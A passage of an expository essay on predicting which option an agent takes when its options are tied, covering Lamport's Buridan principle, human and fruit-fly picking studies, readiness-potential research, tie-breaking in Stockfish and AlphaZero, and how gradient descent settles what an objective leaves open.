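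Engineers rely on this exponential decline when they design arbiters, which are devices that make a discrete decision from a continuous input. A computer needs an arbiter to determine whether a device such as a keyboard has signaled for attention. If the signal is changing just as the computer checks it, a circuit that uses 0 volts for "no" and 5 volts for "yes" may produce 2.5 volts, which some parts of the computer may treat as a yes and others as a no. It hardly matters whether the computer responds now or one instruction later, but it has to do one or the other. Designers reduce the risk by giving the arbiter more time, for example by having it decide whether the computer should respond after the third following instruction instead of the current one. Lamport thinks that some computers probably failed once or twice a week before designers recognized the problem.

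An agent that hesitates for an unusually long time is probably near a tie, so a confident prediction about which option it will take deserves less trust. If the agent has a deadline, it may do neither thing properly, like the driver who stops on the track. Lamport found that psychologists had overlooked these delays. Two models of human reaction times implied that decisions take infinitely long at the point where the correct answer changes, but researchers fitted their data with curves that assumed a limit on decision time.

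### Whether randomness helps

Lamport argues that a donkey can starve by accident even when there are random disturbances. He agrees that they prevent anyone from starving it on purpose, just as small vibrations prevent anyone from balancing a ball on a knife edge. But if the ball starts in a random position, a vibration is as likely to keep it from falling as to knock it off. In the model above, a random change in x can move an agent toward the point of balance as well as away from it.

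Tossing a coin doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that tosses a coin only when its options are tied must first decide whether they are tied, so Lamport's reply about defaults applies again. Tossing every time avoids that decision but ignores the difference between good and bad options. A physical coin could also, in principle, land on its edge.

Even a quantum measurement that can have only two results may not guarantee a decision by a deadline. Lamport considers an arbiter that sends an electron through magnets and detects whether they deflect it up or down. To meet the deadline, the device must confine the electron to a limited region at the start. The uncertainty principle then implies that the electron might have any speed, including one so high that it passes between the two detectors without hitting either. Lamport admits that this analysis covers only one device and that he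 has no general proof.

The argument also depends on continuity. *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* warns that anyone who uses this kind of argument must first prove that the device behaves continuously, and notes that reliable arbiters are possible in some reasonable models that combine discrete and continuous variables. Lamport accepts that no experiment can establish continuity, since every measurement has limited precision. For him, the practical lesson is that some decisions will take much longer than expected. For example, specially designed test circuits can make an arbiter hang for milliseconds when it normally decides within a microsecond.

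An agent can avoid the problem by changing what it has to do. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can stop and take as long as needed to decide which way to go around it. Someone who can't choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can have half of each, which removes the need for a discrete decision. An agent can also decide in advance, but a driver who has decided always to pass the tree on the right will do so even if the tree stands at the right-hand edge of the road.

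### What each way of settling a tie requires a predictor to know

Stone's *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (2014) distinguishes several ways to decide when the agent's reasons don't single out an option, including picking, randomizing and deferring. Each requires the predictor to know something different about the agent.

If the courier follows a habit, the predictor needs to learn the habit and how the courier applies it. *Buridan's Ass*, from Sketchplanations, gives the example of "always left." Someone who knows this rule can predict every tied crossing if they also know which bridge will be on the courier's left. A courier with the same habit who approaches the river from the other side will use the other bridge. The predictor must also know which options the courier considers tied, since the habit may not apply otherwise.

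A courier who defers to the dispatcher can be just as predictable, but the predictor has to study the dispatcher. If the dispatcher wants the courier near the north bridge for the next job, the courier will go north for a reason that isn't part of the courier's own objective. If the dispatcher doesn't care either, the predictor has to find out how the dispatcher settles ties.

With a lottery, the predictor needs to know the odds and which result goes with which bridge. If the courier tosses a coin, someone who sees it land can predict the crossing, provided the courier follows the result. A courier who dislikes the result and tosses again was probably not indifferent. Agents may also randomize to make themselves hard to predict, which raises separate problems in decision theory.

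A courier who simply picks a bridge may not be following a rule they could report or flipping a coin the predictor could watch. The predictor then needs to know what affects the courier at that moment, such as which bridge comes into view first or where the courier is looking. Without this information, the best evidence is a record of what the courier, or similar people, did in similar surroundings.

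## Predicting how people and animals pick

Since a pick doesn't express a preference, knowing people's preferences shouldn't help predict what they will pick. Maoz and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*. Eighteen people rated non-profit organizations, then saw two of the names at a time and pressed a left or right key. In some blocks of trials, they were deciding which organization should receive $1,000. In others, both organizations would receive $500 whichever key they pressed.

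Key presses matched the person's earlier ratings 91% of the time when the money depended on the key, but only 52% of the time when it didn't, close to the 50% expected by chance. When one organization had a much higher rating than the other, the ratings predicted 99% of the presses that affected the money but still only 54% of those that didn't.

Picks were also faster than choices. People took 2.5 seconds on average to choose between organizations with similar ratings and 2.1 seconds when the ratings were far apart, but they picked in about one second in both cases. A fast decision therefore doesn't rule out a tie, because people who know that the key they press won't affect the outcome have no reason to compare the options.

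Picks may still be predictable from something other than preferences. A prediction might use only the layout of the options, or it might also use the individual's past behavior or measurements of its nervous system.

### Position in a row

In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described a study in which 52 passersby, who thought they were taking part in a consumer survey, looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They named the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost.

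That ratio leaves out the two middle pairs, so it isn't enough to work out how often predicting the rightmost pair would be correct. If people chose each middle pair 25% of the time, as they would by chance, they chose the rightmost pair about 40% of the time and the leftmost about 10%.

When the researchers asked people why they had chosen a pair, nobody mentioned its position, and nearly everyone denied that position could have had an effect when asked directly. Any merit people saw in their chosen pair was shared by the other three, so it can't explain why they preferred that pair. Someone who tried to predict the choices by interviewing these people about how they judge stockings would probably have missed position, the only useful predictor.

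Nisbett and Wilson weren't sure why position mattered, but they suggested that shoppers habitually look at everything before they decide, which would favor the garments they see last. They found the effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. Across their studies, most of the things they expected to have an effect on people didn't have one, and many of the things they expected to be irrelevant had one. They admitted that their predictions had been no more accurate than their participants' explanations.

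Christenfeld (1995), in *Choices from Identical Options*, found that shoppers favored the middle instead. When a supermarket product stood in four rows, 71% of purchases came from the middle two, compared with 50% expected by chance, and 29% came from the two end rows. If the two ends were equally popular, someone who had learned from the stockings to bet on an end row would have been right about 15% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

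Christenfeld also studied a men's room with four stalls at a California beach. According to CleanLink's *Which Bathroom Stall Is The Cleanest*, he tracked how often the toilet paper was changed over ten weeks. Figures reproduced on Skeptics Stack Exchange put the stalls' shares of use at 22%, 31%, 29% and 17%, in order from the door. CleanLink says the first stall is the least used, but in these figures the last one is. Toilet paper changes are also an indirect measure of how many people used each stall.

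Later experiments also found a preference for the middle, but the effect was small. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that people shown five items took the central one about 23% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. In the last experiment, researchers pinned five identical pairs of white socks in a column, and people again favored the middle pair and tended to avoid the lower two.

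| Options | Best single guess | How often it is right | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pairs of stockings | Rightmost | About 40%, if the middle pairs got 25% each | 25% |
| Four supermarket rows | The more popular middle row | At least 35.5% | 25% |
| Four restroom stalls | Second from the door | 31% | 25% |
| Five items | Middle | About 23% | 20% |

These are the best guesses in hindsight. A predictor who expected shoppers to favor the middle would still have had to guess which of the two middle rows was more popular. With an advantage of only three percentage points, the predictor would also need about 700 guesses to beat chance by two standard errors.

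The pattern reverses when people pick a route. Christenfeld had people solve mazes, plan routes on maps and walk around a campus, choosing between routes that were equally long and had the same number of turns. They avoided the middle routes and tended to take the first or the last, most often the last. Christenfeld considered whether both patterns come from saving mental effort. Whatever the reason, a predictor has to know what kind of pick someone is making, because a rule learned from supermarket shelves would predict the wrong routes across a campus.

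What a person has recently seen can also affect what they pick. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorize pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon," and later asked them to name a detergent, expecting more of them to say "Tide." Across eight such cues, memorizing the related pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Someone who predicted the expected answer for students who had memorized the related pair would therefore still be wrong 80% of the time. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason for their answers. They were more likely to say that Tide is the best-known detergent or that their mother uses it.

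### A record of past turns

For some animals, an individual's past choices help greatly in predicting its next one, while the layout doesn't help. A fruit fly in a Y-shaped maze has to turn left or right each time it crosses the center. Buchanan, Kain and de Bivort (2015), in *Neuronal control of locomotor handedness in Drosophila*, tracked hundreds of flies at once and found that many had a strong bias to one side that lasted for life.

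The researchers found no way to tell which way a fly tends to turn except by watching it. Flies from inbred strains, which are nearly identical genetically, differed from one another as other flies did. Two left-biased parents did not produce left-biased offspring. The bias was also unrelated to differences in leg length, the direction the gut twists, or how the fly folds its wings.

de Bivort and colleagues (2022) later pooled a decade of these experiments in *Precise Quantification of Behavioral Individuality From 80 Million Decisions Across 183,000 Flies*. The average fly turned right 49.6% of the time. A predictor who knows only the species should therefore always guess left, and will be right 50.4% of the time. Other species can be easier. As Smithsonian Magazine's *Ants Usually Turn Left While Exploring* reports, ants share a bias to the left, so a predictor has some advantage even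 with an ant that nobody has watched before.

The pooled data also make it possible to estimate how much a fly's record is worth. Depending on the strain, the standard deviation of the flies' share of right turns ranged from less than 0.1 to more than 0.2. Call it σ. If the shares follow a normal distribution centered on one half, which is roughly true, a predictor who always bets on each fly's favored side will be right with probability

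1/2 + σ√(2/π)

Guessing that a fly will turn the way it usually does is right 58% of the time when σ, the standard deviation across flies in the probability of turning right, is 0.1, and 66% when it is 0.2. These averages cover very different flies. Some turn the same way nine times out of ten, while others have almost no bias, so their past turns barely help predict the next one.

A strong bias shows up quickly. If a fly turns right 70% of the time, independently at each turn, there is a 98% chance that most of its first 25 turns will be to the right. Watching it for longer makes the predictor more certain that the fly favors right turns, but predicting a right turn every time will still be correct only 70% of the time.

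A record of past choices is a better guide when it comes from similar conditions. When researchers switched the light in the maze on and off, a fly's bias in the light during the first half of the experiment had a correlation of 0.84 with its bias in the light during the second half, but only 0.51 with its bias in the dark. Some flies favored the left in the light and the right in the dark. Biases also drift over days and weeks, so an old record is less useful than a recent one.

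Prediction also depends on what the predictor records. *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* (2025) describes flies walking in an environment with a single visual cue, similar to the sun. A fly will often pick a direction and keep to it for days or weeks, covering tens to hundreds of meters. After twelve hours of darkness, it sets off in the same direction again. When the experimenters rotated the virtual surroundings, the fly turned back to its old heading. Whether it turned left or right depended on the rotation, so a tally of left and right turns could look like chance. A predictor who had recorded the fly's heading relative to the cue could have predicted the turns.

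### Brain wiring in Buridan's paradigm

Biologists have a fly test called Buridan's paradigm, after the donkey. Han, Wei and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Characterizing approach behavior of Drosophila melanogaster in Buridan's paradigm*. A fly with shortened wings walks on a round platform inside a white screen that has two black vertical stripes on opposite sides. Normal flies walk back and forth between the stripes.

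Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues (2020), in *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*, measured how far each fly strayed from the straight line between the stripes. Some flies kept to a narrow path and others meandered. When the researchers tested the same flies on three days, scores from different days correlated at 0.74 to 0.77. As with turning, the trait wasn't inherited. Offspring of the straightest walkers meandered as much as offspring of the least straight.

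To look for the cause, the researchers then tested 103 flies, imaged their brains and traced the dorsal cluster neurons, which connect the two sides of the visual system. This wiring depends partly on chance during development and is much more lopsided in some flies than in others. Flies with more lopsided wiring tended to walk straighter, with a correlation of −0.67 between asymmetry and straying.

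Wiring therefore accounted for about 45% of the variance in the scores (0.67² ≈ 0.45). Using wiring to predict each fly's score could reduce the typical error by about 26%, compared with guessing the average for every fly.

There is good evidence that the wiring affects the path. When the researchers silenced the neurons, the correlation disappeared. When they took 20 of the flies that strayed the most and deprived them of sight in one eye, making their vision lopsided, the flies walked straighter.

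The evidence for using wiring to predict a new fly's path is weaker. The researchers recorded each fly's behavior before examining its brain, then compared 36 measures of behavior with 37 features of anatomy. The strongest correlation among those 1,332 possible pairs will probably be weaker in a new group of flies. The Allen Institute reported that the researchers could predict a fly's wiring by watching it walk, which is the reverse of predicting its walk from its wiring. An earlier walk by the same fly may be a better guide, since its correlation with later walks was at least 0.74, though that figure comes from a different group of flies. Using an earlier walk also doesn't require examining the fly's brain.

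Despite the test's name, path width measures how much a fly meanders, not which stripe it picks. Someone who knew exactly how much a fly would meander still couldn't predict which stripe it would approach first.

It is also unclear how far these individual differences carry over to other settings. *Individuality across environmental context in Drosophila melanogaster* describes a version of the test for tethered flies in flight. Individual flies were somewhat consistent in what they attended to over two days and with stripes of different contrast.

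### Brain activity before a pick

In 1983, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and colleagues published a study in which people moved a hand at a moment of their own choosing. Before each movement, electrodes on the scalp recorded a gradual build-up of negative voltage, called the readiness potential, which began before people reported having decided to move. Libet and others took this as a sign that the brain had already made the decision unconsciously. If so, someone watching the voltage could predict a movement before the person knew about it.

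Libet's participants had no reason to move at one moment instead of another, so they were picking. Maoz and colleagues used their donation task to test whether the same build-up comes before choices that matter. They found a clear build-up before picks but no reliable one before choices. In 14 of the 18 people, the voltage had a significant slope in the last second before a pick, compared with 5 before a choice. The evidence that the build-up was completely absent before choices, and not just weaker, ranged from inconclusive to strong depending on the analysis.

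Even before a pick, the readiness potential does not predict which key the person will press, because it is recorded from an electrode on the midline of the head. A related signal, calculated by comparing the two sides of the brain, does distinguish the hands. This signal was about the same before picks and choices. It reflects preparation for a movement after the person has settled on a hand, so it leaves little time for a forecast.

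It is also doubtful whether the readiness potential can predict when someone will move. To calculate it, researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average the voltage across them in the seconds before. They don't look for similar build-ups in voltage that no movement followed. Suppose a build-up comes before each of 100 movements, and another 900 build-ups occur without a movement. The average would make a build-up look like a reliable sign of movement, but someone who predicted a movement at every build-up would be wrong 90% of the time.

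Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012 that the readiness potential is largely a product of averaging brain activity backward from the moment of movement. In their model, random fluctuations in that activity accumulate, and the person moves when the total reaches a threshold. Because the total changes gradually, it is usually already high just before it crosses the threshold. Averaging back from the crossings therefore produces a smooth build-up that begins before the person has decided anything.

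Maoz and colleagues extended the model to cover which key a person presses. Activity accumulates separately for each key, and the first total to reach the threshold determines which key the person presses. For an easy choice, they set the rates at 0.23 for the higher-rated organization and 0.06 for the other, and the noise level at 0.08. For a pick between the same kind of pair, they set the rates at 0.24 and 0.21 and the noise level at 0.22. With such similar rates and so much noise, the outcome depends mostly on the fluctuations. If the model is right, even an observer with perfect recordings couldn't predict the pick reliably until one total was well ahead, because the fluctuations that determine it wouldn't have happened yet.

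Testing whether a signal predicts picks requires making a guess every time the signal appears, before the pick, and counting the misses as well as the hits. The turning bias of flies can pass this test, because a fly's early turns predict its later ones. Averaging a signal backward from people's movements cannot show that it predicts them, because the average leaves out every case in which the person didn't move.

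## How chess engines choose among equal moves

A chess engine can be easier to predict than a fruit fly. Anyone can read an open-source engine's code to find out how it breaks ties, while researchers could learn a fly's turning bias only by watching the fly. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, is open source, and its main tie-breaking rule is a side effect of a shortcut that makes its search faster.

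### A tie in alpha-beta search

An engine tries each of its possible moves, each reply the opponent could make, and so on for several moves ahead. It then scores the positions it reaches, usually in pawns. A score of +1.00 means the engine is ahead by about the value of a pawn, and 0.00 means the position is level or drawn. The engine assumes the opponent will find the strongest reply, so it gives each move the score of the lowest-scoring reply to it.

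Alpha-beta search saves time by skipping replies that can't affect the decision. Suppose an engine looks only one move and one reply ahead, and has two moves to choose from:

| Move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.00 | +0.70 | 0.00 |

If the engine starts with A, the search goes as follows:

1. The engine scores both replies to A. The lower score is 0.00, so A is worth 0.00, and B now has to beat 0.00.
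2. The engine scores reply 1 to B, which also gives 0.00. The opponent can therefore hold B to 0.00, so B can't beat A.
3. The engine skips reply 2 to B and plays A.

If the engine starts with B, the same steps lead it to play B. It never calculates the exact value of the move it tries later. If reply 2 to B had scored −3.00, B would have been a serious mistake. An engine that started with A would still have stopped at the same point, having established only that B was worth no more than 0.00.

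In *Draw by 3 fold repetition* (2020), a thread on the chess-programming forum TalkChess, someone asked how Stockfish chooses between two moves that both score 0.00. Ronald de Man, a programmer who posts there as syzygy, answered, "First come, first served." This rule applies only to exact ties. De Man also pointed out that Stockfish chooses 0.00 over −0.01, so it plays a move that scores even a hundredth of a pawn higher, regardless of the order in which it tries the moves.

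Uri Blass composed a position with two equally scored moves for *Searching for draw*, a thread that Daniel José started. White has a king on b1, a queen on g6 and pawns on b2 and g2, and Black has a king on g8, a queen on b3 and pawns on b7 and g7. White can give check with the queen on e8 or push a pawn to g3, and engines score both moves at 0.00. White can force a draw by checking forever after the queen move, while Black can do so after the pawn move. Blass prefers the check, because White then has a guaranteed draw and may find something better. He knew of no engine that took this into account, and suggested adding 0.01 to a move's score if the engine can force a draw after it and subtracting 0.01 if the opponent can.

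The scores an engine displays don't reliably show whether two moves are tied. One TalkChess user remembered that an old engine, Rebel Decade, sometimes switched between moves with the same displayed score. He suggested that their real scores might have been 0.001 and 0.002, which the program would have shown as 0.00. A predictor can set Stockfish to score several moves fully, but according to *General terms*, a page of definitions for Stockfish users, the best move it finds is then weaker because it uses some of its effort on the others.

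Settings can also change which moves are tied. Older versions of Stockfish had a contempt setting that made the engine treat a draw as slightly bad. De Man explained that if a draw counts as −0.24, the engine will prefer a move worth −0.23 to any draw.

### Which move comes first

Engines usually search to a depth of one ply, which is one move by one player, then search again to a depth of two, then three, and so on until they run out of time. Each search begins with the best move from the previous one, so a move that is already in first place keeps it in a tie. Suppose A and B have these values at successive depths:

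| Depth | Value of A | Value of B | Engine's best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.10 | 0.00 | A |
| 11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | A |
| 12 | −0.05 | 0.00 | B |
| 13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | B |

The values at depths 11 and 13 are identical, but the engine plays A if it stops at depth 11 and B if it stops at depth 13. To predict the move, one needs to know both the final values and which move was ahead before the tie.

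The order in which an engine tries moves matters throughout the search, because the engine compares moves in every position it examines. It first checks its transposition table, which stores the results of earlier searches. If the table contains a best move for the position, the engine tries that move first. Next it usually tries promising captures, then quiet moves, which don't capture anything. It sorts the moves partly by their history scores, which go up when a move has worked well elsewhere in the search and down when it hasn't.

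In its 2025 source code, Stockfish keeps several kinds of history scores. One kind covers captures, another covers moves made with a particular pawn structure, and others cover moves that follow a particular earlier move, up to six plies back. Stockfish normally resets most of these scores only before a new game, so a search from ten moves earlier can affect how it breaks a tie. Two copies of the engine may therefore play different moves in the same position if they reached it through different games.

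### Random scores for draws

In October 2018, Stockfish's programmers changed how the engine breaks ties between draws. In chess, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs three times. Some positions offer many ways to repeat moves, and Stockfish used to give all of them the same score. As VandeVondele (2018) explained in *Dev Builds » 20181014-1833*, the search could get stuck on one repetition and miss a better option for one of the players.

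His example came from game 53 of TCEC, a computer chess championship. Black, to move, had a queen, two rooks and four pawns against a queen, two rooks and two pawns. The old version of Stockfish still scored the position as a draw at a depth of 50. The new version found at a depth of only 23 that if Black's queen went to e6, White could win by pushing a pawn from d4 to d5.

VandeVondele's solution was to add or subtract the smallest possible amount each time the engine scores a draw. The 2025 code divides the number of positions searched so far by 4. If the remainder is 0 or 1, the draw scores −1 on the engine's internal scale, and if it is 2 or 3, the draw scores +1. The same drawn position can therefore score −1 on one visit and +1 on another, so different repetitions score highest in different iterations. In *Why does stockfish randomise draw evaluations?* (2019), konsolas described an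 earlier version that adjusted draw scores only at depths above 3, a condition that the 2025 function doesn't have.

A predictor who knows how many positions the engine has searched can calculate each draw's score, although programmers call these scores random. If the engine searches the same positions in the same order, each draw gets the same score as before. Adding or removing a single position from the search can change the scores of all later draws.

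The change made little difference in fast games. At a short time limit, the new version won 10,048 of 46,328 games and lost 9,953, which wasn't enough to pass Stockfish's test. It also failed at a longer limit. It passed in very long games, winning 4,512 of 31,789 and losing 4,284, an advantage of about 2.5 Elo rating points.

Random draw scores may also favor some draws over others. Blass pointed out in the *Draw by 3 fold repetition* thread that a player with many ways to force a repetition can expect a higher score, because the search takes the best of them. If each way is equally likely to score −1 or +1, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least one +1 is 50% with one way to draw and 97% with five. Blass thought this would help an engine, since a position with many drawing lines is more likely to contain something better that the search has missed.

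Another change in June 2024 made an exception to "first come, first served." *Dev Builds » 20240623-0929* (xoto10, 2024) explains that Stockfish would sometimes replace its best move with a later one of equal score, to avoid missing good moves. In the 2025 code, this can happen only when the position count is a multiple of 16, and only near the end of the lines the engine is examining. The exception doesn't apply to choosing the move to play, but it can affect that choice indirectly by changing which moves the engine stores and tries first.

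### Time, memory and threads

In a timed game, how deep an engine searches depends on the computer's speed and what else it is running. A slight delay might stop the engine at depth 11 instead of 13, which would change its move in the example above. The announcement of *Stockfish 19* (Stockfish, 2026) describes a single download that detects the processor's features and runs the fastest code for it. The same file can therefore search deeper on one computer than on another in the same time.

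Stockfish also takes longer over a move when its choice of best move keeps changing. The 2025 code multiplies the planned thinking time by several factors. One of them is about 0.99 when the best move has been stable and, with one thread, rises to about 2.84 after a single change of best move in the latest iteration. An observer can therefore treat a long pause as evidence of a near-tie, as with the hesitating agents in Lamport's argument, though the engine also takes longer when its position is getting worse.

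A chess engine searching with one thread gives the same move every time under identical conditions. In *Stockfish randomicity* (2023), a discussion started by the user amchess, de Man called this "a kind of fake determinism." Changing the size of the transposition table can change the move, because a smaller table fills up sooner and the engine then has to overwrite old results. Changing the Zobrist values, which are arbitrary numbers that the engine uses to decide where to store each position, can also change the move.

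When Stockfish uses several threads (parts of a program that can run at the same time), they search the same position and share one transposition table, so each can use what the others have found. The operating system decides how much running time each thread gets, depending on what else the computer is doing. A thread may therefore find different results in the table each time the engine runs the same search, as a reply in *arm 1 cpu 1 thread and stockfish nondeterministic* explained. This can happen even on a computer with a single processor core, because the threads take turns.

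One user tested this in 2018. In *stockfish different evaluation values*, tissatussa ran Stockfish 9 twice on the same position, with two threads and a fixed depth of 28, restarting the program in between:

| Run | Best move | Score | Positions searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Queen to f3 | −0.52 | 200,091,038 |
| Second | Bishop to d2 | −0.50 | 215,603,372 |

With one thread, the output was identical each time if tissatussa restarted the program. Without a restart, the engine used results left in its table. Another user, testing on a phone, also got identical replies with one thread and occasional differences with two. These small tests show that extra threads can change the move, but a predictor can't use them to estimate how often this happens. The official Stockfish documentation recommends using all but one or two of a computer's threads, so most people who follow its advice will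 run a search they can't repeat exactly.

Programmers could make the threads repeatable, but the engine would lose much of the benefit of having them. In *Crafty 25.6 search stability* (2020), another TalkChess discussion, Peter Österlund described trying this with his engine Texel. He made the threads take turns in a fixed order, so that only one could use the shared table at a time. With four threads and a fixed depth, Texel then searched the same number of positions and found the same line of play every time.

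At first, all the threads except one searched identical positions, which made any beyond the second useless. Österlund fixed this partly by giving each a different short delay at the start. He then played the versions against each other:

| Version of Texel | Rating gain over one thread |
|---|---|
| Two threads, ordinary | 82 Elo |
| Two threads, repeatable | 19 Elo |
| Four threads, repeatable | 32 Elo |

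Making the two-thread search repeatable thus removed about three quarters of the gain from the second thread. This supports de Man's view that a parallel search can't be both deterministic and efficient. Texel is only one engine, but Österlund expected engines that share more data between threads to do worse. He added that even the repeatable version would not play the same moves in ordinary games, because the clock would stop the search at different points. The same is true of almost all engines running on one thread.

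### Engines that count visits

DeepMind built AlphaZero to learn chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It runs many simulations from the current position, guided by a neural network, instead of using alpha-beta search. Each simulation follows moves that have done well so far, that the network gives a high probability, or that earlier simulations have rarely tried. Most simulations eventually go to the moves that look best, and AlphaZero chooses what to play based on the number of visits to each move.

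The rule is the same as in DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo Zero. As *AlphaGo Zero self-play temperature* quotes it, the probability of playing move a is proportional to

N(a)^(1/τ)

Here N(a) is the number of visits to the move and τ, the temperature, controls how much the program randomizes. As τ approaches zero, the move with the most visits becomes certain. Suppose a search visits A 500 times, B 400 times and C 100 times:

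| Temperature | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 10 | 35% | 35% | 30% |

AlphaGo Zero used a temperature of 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game to vary the positions, and then always played the most visited move. AlphaZero also sampled with a temperature of 1 up to move 30 in training, according to DeepMind's Matthew Lai in *Alphazero news* (2018). Lai added that there was no value cutoff, so the program could sometimes play a move it had scored as much worse than the best.

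For some of its matches, DeepMind wanted AlphaZero to vary its moves without playing bad ones. During the first 30 plies, the program chose at random with a temperature of 10, but only among moves whose estimated value was within 1% of the best. If the visit counts in the table belonged to three such moves, someone who knew all three counts could predict the move correctly only 35% of the time.

An engine that chooses the most-visited move breaks ties differently from one that uses alpha-beta search, even with no randomness in the final choice. If two moves keep the same estimated value throughout, the search visits them roughly in proportion to the probabilities the network initially gave them. If the network gave move A three times the probability of move B, A will get about three times as many visits, and the engine will play it. Predicting the tie-break therefore requires looking at the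 network's training, because the code doesn't determine which move the network favors.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's method, has a second temperature that changes these starting probabilities. *Announcing AlphaZero.jl*, a post about a similar program, explains that this policy temperature is typically above 1, which makes the probabilities more even, while the temperature for selecting moves is typically below 1. With a policy temperature of 2, the three-to-one preference for A would shrink to about 1.7 to one. A would still get more visits if the values stayed equal, but B would need a smaller advantage in value to overtake it.

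### When every move wins or every move loses

If every move wins and the engine scores moves only by whether they win, all the moves are tied. An engine that broke these ties arbitrarily might never finish the game, because it could keep moving from one winning position to another. Programmers therefore give engines a secondary goal. For example, when Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it gives quicker mates a higher score, and when it can't avoid checkmate, it gives a higher score to lines that delay it longer.

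For positions with few pieces, engines can look up the result in a tablebase, a database of the correct outcomes for every position it covers. De Man's Syzygy tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces. They record whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss, and its distance to zeroing, which is how long it will take to reach the next capture or pawn move. This distance matters because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, either of which resets the count to zero.

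Engines with different secondary goals can choose different moves. Suppose move A pushes a pawn and leads to checkmate in 25 moves, while move B leads to checkmate in 9 moves with no captures or pawn moves on the way. An engine that minimizes the distance to zeroing (the next capture or pawn move) will play A, and one that minimizes the distance to checkmate will play B. A predictor can be sure that either engine will win, but needs to know the engine's secondary goal to predict its move.

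Stockfish combines a tablebase with its ordinary search. The 2025 code groups the available moves by tablebase rank and searches only the top group when looking for a single best move. During the search, it looks up only positions that immediately follow a capture or a pawn move, and it subtracts one unit from the value of a win for every ply needed to reach that position. This favors wins that reach a capture or a pawn move sooner. If two moves are still tied, the "first come, first served" rule applies again.

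The same code also ranks draws. A position that would be a win without the 50-move rule scores 2 units above an ordinary draw, and one that would be a loss scores 2 units below. A predictor also shouldn't assume that Stockfish will play the line it displays. Since Stockfish 17, the engine has shown a complete sequence to checkmate for tablebase wins, but according to the description, each move is guaranteed only to preserve the result. The engine searches again on its next turn and may find another winning move.

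Go programs had a similar problem with points. A player wins at Go by finishing with more points, even if the margin is only half a point. Many programs that used tree search maximized only their chance of winning, so when far ahead they often made slack moves, which gave away points without endangering the win. Suppose one move gives a program a 98.9% chance of winning and an average lead of 20 points, while another gives it a 99.2% chance and an average lead of 1 point. The program will play the second move, but a person who expected it to maximize its lead would predict the first.

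KataGo, a Go program that David Wu released in 2019, also plays to increase its score. If each point of its lead counted as much as an extra 0.1% chance of winning, the move with a 98.9% chance of winning and a 20-point lead would be worth 98.9 + 2.0 = 100.9, and the move with a 99.2% chance and a 1-point lead would be worth 99.2 + 0.1 = 99.3. KataGo would then choose the first move, which has a slightly lower chance of winning but a much bigger lead. A score term like this therefore changes the objective as well as breaking ties. It also makes the program easier to predict when it is far ahead, because moves with almost the same chance of winning can lead to very different scores.

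### Reproducing a move exactly

The surest way to predict an engine's move is to run the same engine under the same conditions. To do this, the predictor needs:

- **The exact version and settings.** These include the neural network, any contempt setting and the number of moves that the engine scores fully. Stockfish's Skill Level setting also matters, because the engine deliberately adds randomness to its choice when it plays below full strength.
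- **The whole game so far.** The position on the board doesn't show which positions have already occurred, how close the game is to a draw under the 50-move rule, or what is in the engine's history scores.
- **The size and contents of the transposition table.** If the engine had just started, the predictor can begin with an empty table. Otherwise, the predictor has to repeat the earlier searches too.
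- **The number of threads.** With one thread, the search is repeatable. With several, the predictor would need to know the order in which they used the shared table, which engines don't normally record.
- **The point at which the search stopped.** A count of positions searched is better than a time, which may not produce the same search twice even on the same computer.
- **The tablebases installed.** Without them, the engine may not recognize that two moves lead to the same result.
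- **The temperature and the random numbers**, if the engine samples its moves. The hardware can also matter for an engine with a neural network, since small rounding errors can change a close decision, as they can in language models.

A predictor who lacks some of this information can still estimate how likely each move is. In the thread that amchess started, the programmer Connor McMonigle suggested running Stockfish's search many times with slightly different starting conditions and counting how often it chose each move. If move A comes up in 240 of 400 runs, its estimated probability is 60%, with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. The runs should vary only the conditions the predictor doesn't know. For example, if the real engine uses one thread and a table of known size, varying the table size in the runs would make its move seem less predictable than it is.

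## How training settles what the objective leaves open

A programmer can read how Stockfish breaks ties, but nobody writes a tie-breaking rule for a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the network scores well, and many combinations of weights may score equally well. A learning method's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others is called its inductive bias. One therefore has to know something about a trained agent's training to predict what it will do when several actions satisfy its objective equally well.

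### Two weights and one equation

Suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a correct output of 2, so the model is perfect whenever

w1 + w2 = 2

The squared error, (w1 + w2 − 2)², is zero for infinitely many pairs of weights. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to the slope of the error with respect to that weight. This slope is 2(w1 + w2 − 2) for both weights, so every step changes them by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant.

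If the weights start at (0, 0) and the step size is 0.1, the first step adds 0.4 to each, the second adds 0.24, and they approach (1, 1). If they start at (1, 0), the first weight stays 1 larger than the second, and the weights approach (1.5, 0.5). Both solutions fit the training example perfectly, but given inputs of 1 and 0, the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 1.5.

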